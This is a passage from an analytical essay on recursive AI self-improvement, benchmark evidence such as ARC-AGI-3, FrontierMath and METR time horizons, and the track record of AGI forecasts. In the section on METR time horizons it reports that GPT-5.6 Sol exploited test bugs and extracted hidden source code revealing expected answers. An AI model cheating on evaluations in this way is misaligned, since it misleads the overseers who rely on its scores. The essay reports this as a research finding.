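Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a more detailed argument. He models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it, which he calls "optimization power", divided by the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit, which he calls "recalcitrance".

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. After the first whole brain emulation, engineers could quickly simplify the model or copy other brains. An AI could absorb a library of knowledge or run on more hardware. Existing software might be one insight away from superintelligence, or a system might suddenly become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself. Thorstad accepts that emulations, knowledge and hardware could bring real improvements, but sees no reason to expect these to continue for long. He thinks the suggestions about a missing insight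 and a sudden gain in reasoning restate the hypothesis, since Bostrom gives no evidence that either will happen.

Bostrom also uses a numerical example. Suppose that a constant amount of human effort doubles a system's intelligence I every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. This requires recalcitrance to fall in proportion to 1/I. Once the system is contributing as much effort as the humans do, its growth follows

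I' = (c + I)I,

where c is the human effort and I also stands for the effort of the system itself. From that point, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad objects that chip designers' effort was not constant and that intelligence did not double whenever transistor counts did. Both points are correct, but he also says that the recalcitrance of hardware increased, which confuses two measures. Bostrom uses "recalcitrance" to mean the effort needed to add one unit, whereas Bloom's 18-fold increase is in the effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip. A doubling in 2014 took 18 times the effort of one in 1971 but added about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold.

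Thorstad's conclusion about intelligence could still be right. If each doubling of transistors adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, the effort needed to add each unit of intelligence rose 18-fold. So he and Bostrom disagree mainly about how much useful research a better machine can do, and neither measures it.

### Turning the dispute into a number

Economists who study innovation have an equation that makes the question measurable. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given computer can do with it, and let L be the amount of research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a version of an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

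A'/A = k L^λ A^(−β).

The constant k sets the pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder each further improvement becomes.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate A'/A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and it rises over time only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this with the ratio

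r = λ/β,

which is called the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 3.7 years |
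| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 7 years |

The equation reaches a singularity after about seven and a half years if r is 1.2, but never does if r is 0.8. Even at 0.8, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in seven years. Near the threshold, the exact value of r determines the long-run outcome but makes a much smaller difference to the first decade.

Progress could therefore be very fast even if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, because many AI researchers have just started work. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times more capable in under a year before progress slows substantially. If r were 3 instead, each doubling would take 63 percent as long as the last, and capability in the equation would reach infinity in under three months.

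### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in the research effort behind it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways of doing this and applies them to several fields. Epoch AI and Forethought report the results.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | 0.83 | Detailed record of improvements and tests |
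| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | One average growth rate |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | One average growth rate |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | One average growth rate |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | One average growth rate |
| Whole US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Long-run productivity and research effort |

The Stockfish estimate has by far the best data. Whenever the engine's developers add an improvement, they estimate how many rating points it gains. Epoch's researchers converted those points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and measured effort by the number of tests of proposed changes. The standard error is 0.15, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, there is still roughly a one in eight chance that r is above 1 for chess.

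The estimates for the other four software fields are very uncertain. Each combines one average rate of progress with a count of the people publishing in the field, and none is significantly different from 1. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Some of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The vision estimate measures the computation needed to train a system, but the argument about running more AI researchers depends on the computation needed to use one.

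Eth and Davidson of Forethought argue that these estimates are too low for AI because they omit new capabilities and much of the gain from methods applied after the main training, such as prompting and fine-tuning. They think that accounting for each omission could roughly double r, and they put its current value at about 1 to 4. They also cite a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general, based on a median efficiency improvement of 28 percent a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year.

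The adjustments are reasonable, but they rest mostly on judgment, and the answer depends on them. Without them, r is slightly below 1 in the best-measured field. The figures for the US economy are well below 1, but they cover research in all industries, much of which depends on slow physical work. They are a reason not to assume that r is usually above 1, but not a good estimate for software. Forethought expects r to fall eventually whatever its present value, since it must reach zero when no further improvement is possible.

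### Computing power for experiments

All these estimates come from periods in which computers were also improving, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from better hardware. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. By one estimate, experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and the final training of its products used 10 percent. A million AI systems doing research on the same shared computers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

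Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), estimate how much this matters. They assume that at AI companies, software efficiency triples each year, computing power grows 3.7-fold and the research workforce grows 2.3-fold. They give computing power a weight of two-thirds in research input and people a weight of one-third. On those figures, total research input also roughly triples each year, so r is close to 1. But if computing power is fixed, adding AI researchers raises only the part of the input weighted at one-third, so the effective value of r falls to about a third, far below the threshold.

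This calculation assumes that researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power by thinking harder. If they can't, research effort approaches a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. If thinking is a good substitute for experiments, scarce computing power does little to break the loop. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which is true from how AI companies respond to changes in the relative cost of researchers and computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls their results inconclusive.

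Forethought lists several ways around the shortage. More efficient software lets the same computers run more experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also catch mistakes before running an experiment and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. Even so, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed, which leaves open whether runaway growth would follow.

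Small experiments will not help if the best ideas only work at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software for training language models improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability C depends on software A and training computing power T as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T.

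If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing. They also suggest an explanation more favourable to an explosion. Perhaps researchers found methods suited to ever larger computers because they knew larger computers were coming, and would have found other methods if hardware had stayed the same.

Training time is another possible obstacle, because an improved design is of little use until someone has trained a model with it. The largest models take months to train. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much this delay matters with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

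R = χa/σ.

Here a is how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that remains after testing, review and training, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the next improvement becomes. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 3 percent, half of that gain remains, and the next improvement is 1 percent harder. Then R is 1.5. Small gains grow from one generation to the next when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

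If an improvement takes τ years to affect research, extra progress cannot compound faster than ln(R)/τ a year, however large the research budget. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the extra progress takes at least ten months to double. Forethought answers that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could make training three times faster and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. This would keep progress accelerating for a while, but Ord's doubt that rounds of development can become arbitrarily short still applies, since testing and installing a new system also take time.

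Even people who take a software explosion seriously expect it to be limited. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden put the chance that it would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 percent. Their model depends on the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software, the losses from having many researchers work in parallel, and r. Nobody has measured any of these well. Three years of progress in one would still be far less than the growth that Thorstad argues against, so he could be right that sustained growth is unlikely even if they are right that a dangerous burst is fairly likely.

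### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing a considerable amount of AI research, so researchers no longer had to rely only on comparisons with chips and chess engines. But the 26 percent figure that Sandberg cites from Anthropic comes from ratings by the company's own Claude models, and outsiders cannot easily check those ratings.

Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work would not show how much faster research is going. If AI did 26 percent of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the job would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger if AI also does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, or smaller if people spend much of their time checking AI's output.

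Cunningham and colleagues collect other measurements. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview chose better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

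Most of these figures come from companies describing their own products, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. In one experiment, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI tools from early 2025. Lines of code are also a doubtful measure of research. The figures are better evidence that use of AI in research is rising quickly than that research is going several times faster.

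Cunningham and colleagues used the available data to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate without growth in human labour or computing power. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Their calculation can be put as follows:

1. Software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.
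2. Doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points.
3. Those 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort if progress is to keep accelerating.
4. This requires each point to add about 15 percent to research effort.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. If AI added nothing to research productivity at the start and made staff four times as productive by the end, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. The feedback loop would then have a little over half the strength needed for AI progress to accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop may be weaker than this. They conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but that the feedback seemed to be getting stronger.

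The conclusion is plausible, but fairly small changes to the inputs would reverse it. The 9 percent figure is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight, each of those points would have added about 17 percent, above the threshold. The assumption that software efficiency triples each year is also uncertain. One estimate they cite puts the increase at tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent if nothing else changed. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests that effort may be growing faster than they assume.

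Acceleration could also be limited to certain tasks. AI systems are best at work whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45%, and even making that process free would cut the total by only 50%. Progress speeds up until the process that AI cannot improve makes up most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They also think that, in the near term, AI's ability to improve software is more likely to accelerate than its ability to do the wider range of work that matters to the economy. Acceleration limited to software would be a form of recursive self-improvement, but it would not by itself lead to a technological singularity.

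Two other feedback loops would make acceleration easier. Companies can spend the revenue from better AI on more computers, which relaxes the limit on experiments. Companies also learn from one another. In Burtsev's model, two labs might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they reach 1.1. Researchers who measure only one company could therefore miss a feedback loop that runs through the whole industry.

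### Testing whether the exponent is above 1

Jafari and colleagues propose a statistical test for runaway growth that uses AI companies' records. Analysts would estimate φ, the exponent of the growth equation, for AI capability over successive periods and check whether it stays above 1.

The test needs a measure of capability that stays the same throughout. Jafari and colleagues suggest using a fixed set of tasks with published procedures, and checking that separate sets of tasks give matching results. They would also record computing power, electricity use, data, spending and how fast machines can move information, because a limit on any of these could prevent a singularity even with φ above 1.

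The scale used to measure capability undermines the test. It tracks how far a system's errors have fallen towards the lowest possible level on each task. If errors start at twice that minimum, capability can rise by at most ln(2), or about 0.69 units, before errors reach the minimum. Capability therefore cannot become infinite on this scale, whatever the estimated value of φ. A value above 1 could indicate a period of acceleration, but a test for runaway growth would need tasks that keep getting harder, or a measure such as the cost of achieving a fixed result.

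A more general problem is that growth in spending can look like feedback. Suppose that AI contributes nothing to research and that each year's progress is proportional to a budget that triples annually. Capability will soon grow about threefold a year too, and φ will be close to 1. If the budget's growth rate also rose, φ could exceed 1 without any feedback. Burtsev similarly argues that AI progress can be fast without feeding on itself, and that a feedback loop that has just become strong enough for runaway growth may at first look like ordinary progress.

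A convincing test would therefore estimate how AI changes research while allowing for everything else that is growing. Cunningham and colleagues list the records it would need, most of which only AI companies have:

- the computing power used to train each model since 2024, to show how fast software efficiency is improving
- spending on researchers, experiments, data and AI labour, recorded separately
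- the share of technical advances that AI produced
- the effect of each new model on research output, preferably from randomised experiments

Randomised experiments would be the most informative. A company could give some teams a newer model, more computing power or both, and compare their progress. The results would show how far AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, which is the main unanswered question about r. Such experiments are expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper survey that asks research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

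Even with good data, finding the answer would take years. If software efficiency doubles every six months at first, the sixth doubling takes 4.2 months when r is 1.2 and 8.5 months when r is 0.8, using the exponents in the table above. That difference would be easy to see, but the first five doublings take between two and three years. During that time, computing power would have to stay fixed, or analysts would have to correct for its growth. By then, a loop with r at 1.2 would have made the software 32 times more efficient.

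## What the abilities of current AI systems show

AI systems have become far more capable, and many people see the rapid gains of 2025 and 2026 as confirmation that AGI is coming. Most of the evidence consists of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare systems.

A benchmark score supports the prediction that present methods will lead to AGI only if the benchmark measures the ability in question and the score is more likely if the prediction is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives the prediction a 50 percent chance and expects that, if it is false, present methods will produce systems that are good only at closed tasks, which have definite rules and answers that a computer can check. A model then does very well on a new test. If this result was 90 percent likely if the prediction is true and 60 percent likely if it is false, Bayes' rule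 raises the person's confidence from 50 to 60 percent. If it was only 10 percent likely if the prediction is false, their confidence rises to 90 percent.

### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designed ARC-AGI-3 to test whether an AI system can learn something new. The benchmark consists of 135 simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People with no training solved all of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score on each level depends on how many actions the AI needs:

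score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1 percent, so trying moves at random scores almost nothing. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. The score is therefore not the share of games solved. People don't all get 100 percent either, because the human standard is the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48 percent on the public games.

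When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 percent. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called this result both "scandalously" good and bad, because it was almost 20 times the previous OpenAI model's score but far below human performance. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness.

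A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on the model's moves and determines how much of its earlier work remains available to it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
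|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves instead raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

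François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark, and one test supports this. A hand-made harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1 percent on a game the harness's designers knew, but the model scored zero on an unfamiliar game.

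The right figure for comparing models over time is 62.7 percent. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but those scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet made this mistake too. The 99.9 percent figure seems fairer for judging what Astra can do, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness.

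ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not call Astra AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have a narrow format, predictable mechanics and definite goals. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games test only a few human skills.

### Research mathematics

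FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems with definite answers. Its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to challenge professional mathematicians. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. Epoch later found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. Astra scored 97.6 percent on that tier. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Epoch declared the tier saturated in September, after Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

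The two scores come from different sets of problems, but the corrections explain little of the rise. If 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and models could get no credit for them, a model that solved 5 percent of the full set would have solved about 9 percent of the sound problems.

Astra's result is strong evidence that AI can solve very hard problems posed by others. It is weaker evidence that AI can do mathematical research as a whole, which also includes deciding what is worth proving and noticing when a question is badly framed.

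### Tasks measured in hours

ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR tried to avoid this by measuring each model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing test was both easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and graded every task by how long it takes a human expert. One set has 66 short software steps that take one to thirty seconds, and another has problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

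METR then measures how often a model succeeds at each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a three-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a 48-hour one. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that anyone can safely leave the model a day's work.

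*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon doubled about every 140 days over the whole period, but the doubling time fell from about 190 days between GPT-4 and o1 to about 100 days between o1 and Opus 4.6.

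When METR fits a line to all its models, its estimates of the doubling time also vary, from 89 to 207 days, mainly because they start at different dates. The estimate is 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 for those since 2023, and about 200 for those since 2019. If progress sped up in 2024, the 89-day estimate is the better guide to the near future, but it depends on fewer models, so a few unusual results can change it more.

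The latest results are also the least certain. METR needs tasks that a model usually fails in order to find where its success rate falls to one half, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection. METR's confidence interval for the model's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 would be about 150 days if the horizon were 5 hours instead of 12, and about 65 days if it were 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. A line through many models is less sensitive to one bad measurement, but METR found each new model harder to measure. By May 2026 it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

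Cheating adds to the uncertainty, because the time horizon that METR (2026) measured for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR found that the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

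Extending the trend from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours requires almost four doublings. From February 2026, that would take until early 2027 if the doubling time is 89 days, or until spring 2028 if it is 207 days. Both dates assume that the pace will hold and that a month-long project differs from a short task only in length. Any conclusion about AGI from this trend also assumes that skill at software carries over to other work. Second Thoughts argues that METR's original study provides little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

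Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects to using human time as the measure of difficulty. A model that writes complicated programs can fail at something that takes a person a few seconds, such as counting the letters in a word. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR took its human times from a small and biased sample of people. These objections make the number of hours doubtful, particularly outside software. They do less to weaken the finding that newer models can do much longer software tasks than older ones, because moderate errors in the human times could not produce a rise from minutes to hours.

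### Limits that did not last

The gains are most impressive when compared with what people expected AI to find difficult. Before the release of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's staff expected people to remain more efficient than AI, and thought that even an AI that could solve a game would need much more exploration than a person. About six months after the release, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Astra used the Provider Adapter, and the comparison doesn't count its computation between moves, but the result still refutes the expectation as ARC Prize stated it.

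Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail tests kept out of their training data also looks doubtful. ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for its official scores, and Astra did very well on them.

METR's trend has also passed a simple test against later data. In early 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and METR's study that March put the doubling time at about seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached a little over three hours by February 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was 5 hours. People who expected the trend to slow that year were wrong, and forecasting panels have also tended to underestimate benchmark progress.

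These results are strong evidence against the view that present methods can only repeat what is in their training data, because Astra's scores would have been very unlikely if that view were true. They are much weaker evidence for distinguishing AGI from systems that excel only at closed tasks, because both are likely to make rapid gains on such tasks.

### Which ability improved

A high score may also reflect familiarity with a type of test. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles without seeing the private games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its score with results from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over the earlier Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built around common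 mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind. Anthropic has not explained the gain, and one small private test cannot establish the cause, but the ARC-AGI-3 score alone probably exaggerates how much general reasoning improved.

Landgrebe and Smith describe a similar gap in programming. Leading models scored above 70 percent on a well-known public test, but comparable models scored only about 23 percent on a new one that included code its designers had kept private. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks were also longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only part of the difference. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people make it their target.

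Testing a hypothesis normally includes checking for rival explanations, but AI researchers often skip this step. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 2024 critique of unscientific AGI claims by Altmeyer and colleagues. They argue that researchers have incentives to ignore rival explanations and often fail to state a strong null hypothesis, meaning the result they would expect if the exciting claim were false. They also criticize a study whose conclusions relied on the vagueness of the term "world model". If the claim is that a model has general reasoning, a suitable null hypothesis would be that it has learned only one type of puzzle. Researchers could test this by changing the type of puzzle without making it harder for people.

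### No agreed finishing line

No test could show that AGI had arrived unless people agreed on what AGI is. The field has no accepted operational definition, which would list the tests and passing scores in advance. ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns new skills, while OpenAI's 2018 definition requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. An AI that learned every new game as quickly as a person but couldn't run a business could meet the first definition and fail the second.

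When OpenAI launched Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back and decide that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his remark alongside the doubts of outside researchers. Brockman did not name a test result that would show he was wrong, so no benchmark result could contradict him.

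Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the shared term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement, and that AI researchers should drop AGI as their main goal in favour of several specific ones. They are also wary of ARC-AGI and similar benchmarks, which they think encourage the pursuit of top scores. Their argument is a good reason not to treat any score as the arrival of AGI. But tests can still measure specific abilities without an agreed definition of AGI, such as Astra's ability to learn ARC Prize's games.

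In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that people with similar training who look at the same data reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition of AGI. They suggest watching for concrete signs, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own. If that happened, they write, people who expect AGI to take a long time would have to revise their assumptions.

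### Work that is hard to score

Benchmarks favour tasks on which AI can improve. Their designers usually need answers that a computer can check, and developers can use the same kind of checking to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. AI may therefore progress faster on such tasks than on the rest of human work.

METR has acknowledged that its original tasks differ from real work in that they can be scored automatically, involve no other people or AI agents, and rarely limit resources or penalize mistakes. They also don't require finding out what a client wants or getting colleagues to agree that the result is good, as an employee may have to do.

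METR's newer tests include some of what its earlier ones lacked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of the results. In one test, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judging quality, which matters in any research.

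*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a similar outcome. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, and the authors may have judged work on their own questions harshly. Still, the agents succeeded at the programming and failed at research judgement, as the closed-task view would predict. AI can speed up research without this judgement, and most of the help METR found at Anthropic in November came from people using AI as an assistant.

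AI systems also do badly on some tasks that computers or experts can score, if the tasks are long and realistic enough. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested agents in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12 percent, and Astra scored 9.6 percent. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some of the scores, and Astra comes first if the three fields with active filters are left out. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so have a commercial interest in finding things that models cannot yet do.

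Factual reliability is another weakness. The best model scored 54 on a test that measures both knowledge and made-up answers on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines work inside AI companies instead of benchmarks. Naam finds that the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. This evidence is valuable because the work was not designed as a test. However, staff may give better models harder or vaguer assignments, which would hide some of the improvement.

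Low scores on a new benchmark are weak evidence that AI has reached a limit. Designers look for tasks that current models fail, so nearly every new benchmark starts with low scores. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and ARC-AGI-3 did so in about six months. The speed of improvement on work that is hard to score would be much more informative. SemiAnalysis plans to update its GDPx benchmark every three to six months. If GDPx scores in law and finance rose as quickly as ARC-AGI-3 scores did, and models also began to design evaluations that METR's researchers wanted to use, it would be hard to argue that AI progress is confined to closed tasks.

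## How dated predictions by individuals have turned out

People have predicted when human-level machines would arrive since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The record of these predictions helps to show how far to trust current ones, but it is limited. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

A fair score requires fixed wording, a deadline, and a judge other than the forecaster. It also requires comparing the forecast with a simple alternative, such as a forecast that nothing will change, because anyone can score well by predicting the obvious.

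If the forecast is a probability, a common measure is the Brier score,

score = (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who was 90 percent sure in 1970 that AGI would exist by 2000 scores 0.81, and someone who gave it a 5 percent chance scores 0.0025. The simplest rival to any AGI forecast is "not by then". This rival has beaten every confident forecast of AGI whose deadline has passed, but if AGI does arrive, anyone relying on it will have had no warning.

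Vague wording can change a prediction's score completely. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to grade the book's predictions. In the discussion under Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, one volunteer reports marking the claim about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true. Kurzweil scores 50 percent if these are two predictions and zero if they are one. A judge who counted a single experimental road as "in use" could give him 100 percent.

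### The first deadlines

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do "any work a man can do" | 1985 | Wrong |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" | End of the 20th century | Did not happen |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is substantially solved "within a generation" | 1990s | Wrong |
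| Hans Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer matches the brain's computing power | 2010 | Right, on his estimate of the brain |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | People have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | 2023 | Wrong on the usual reading |
| Ray Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

Simon and Minsky were among the founders of AI research, so lack of expertise does not explain their mistakes. Simon's forecast is easy to check because he gave a number of years. Minsky's "generation" has no exact length, but his forecast was wrong whether it means 25 years or 40.

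Good was more careful than Simon. His phrase "more probable than not" could mean 51 percent, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, hardly worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. His error was therefore much smaller than Simon's, although both expected far more progress in the twentieth century than occurred.

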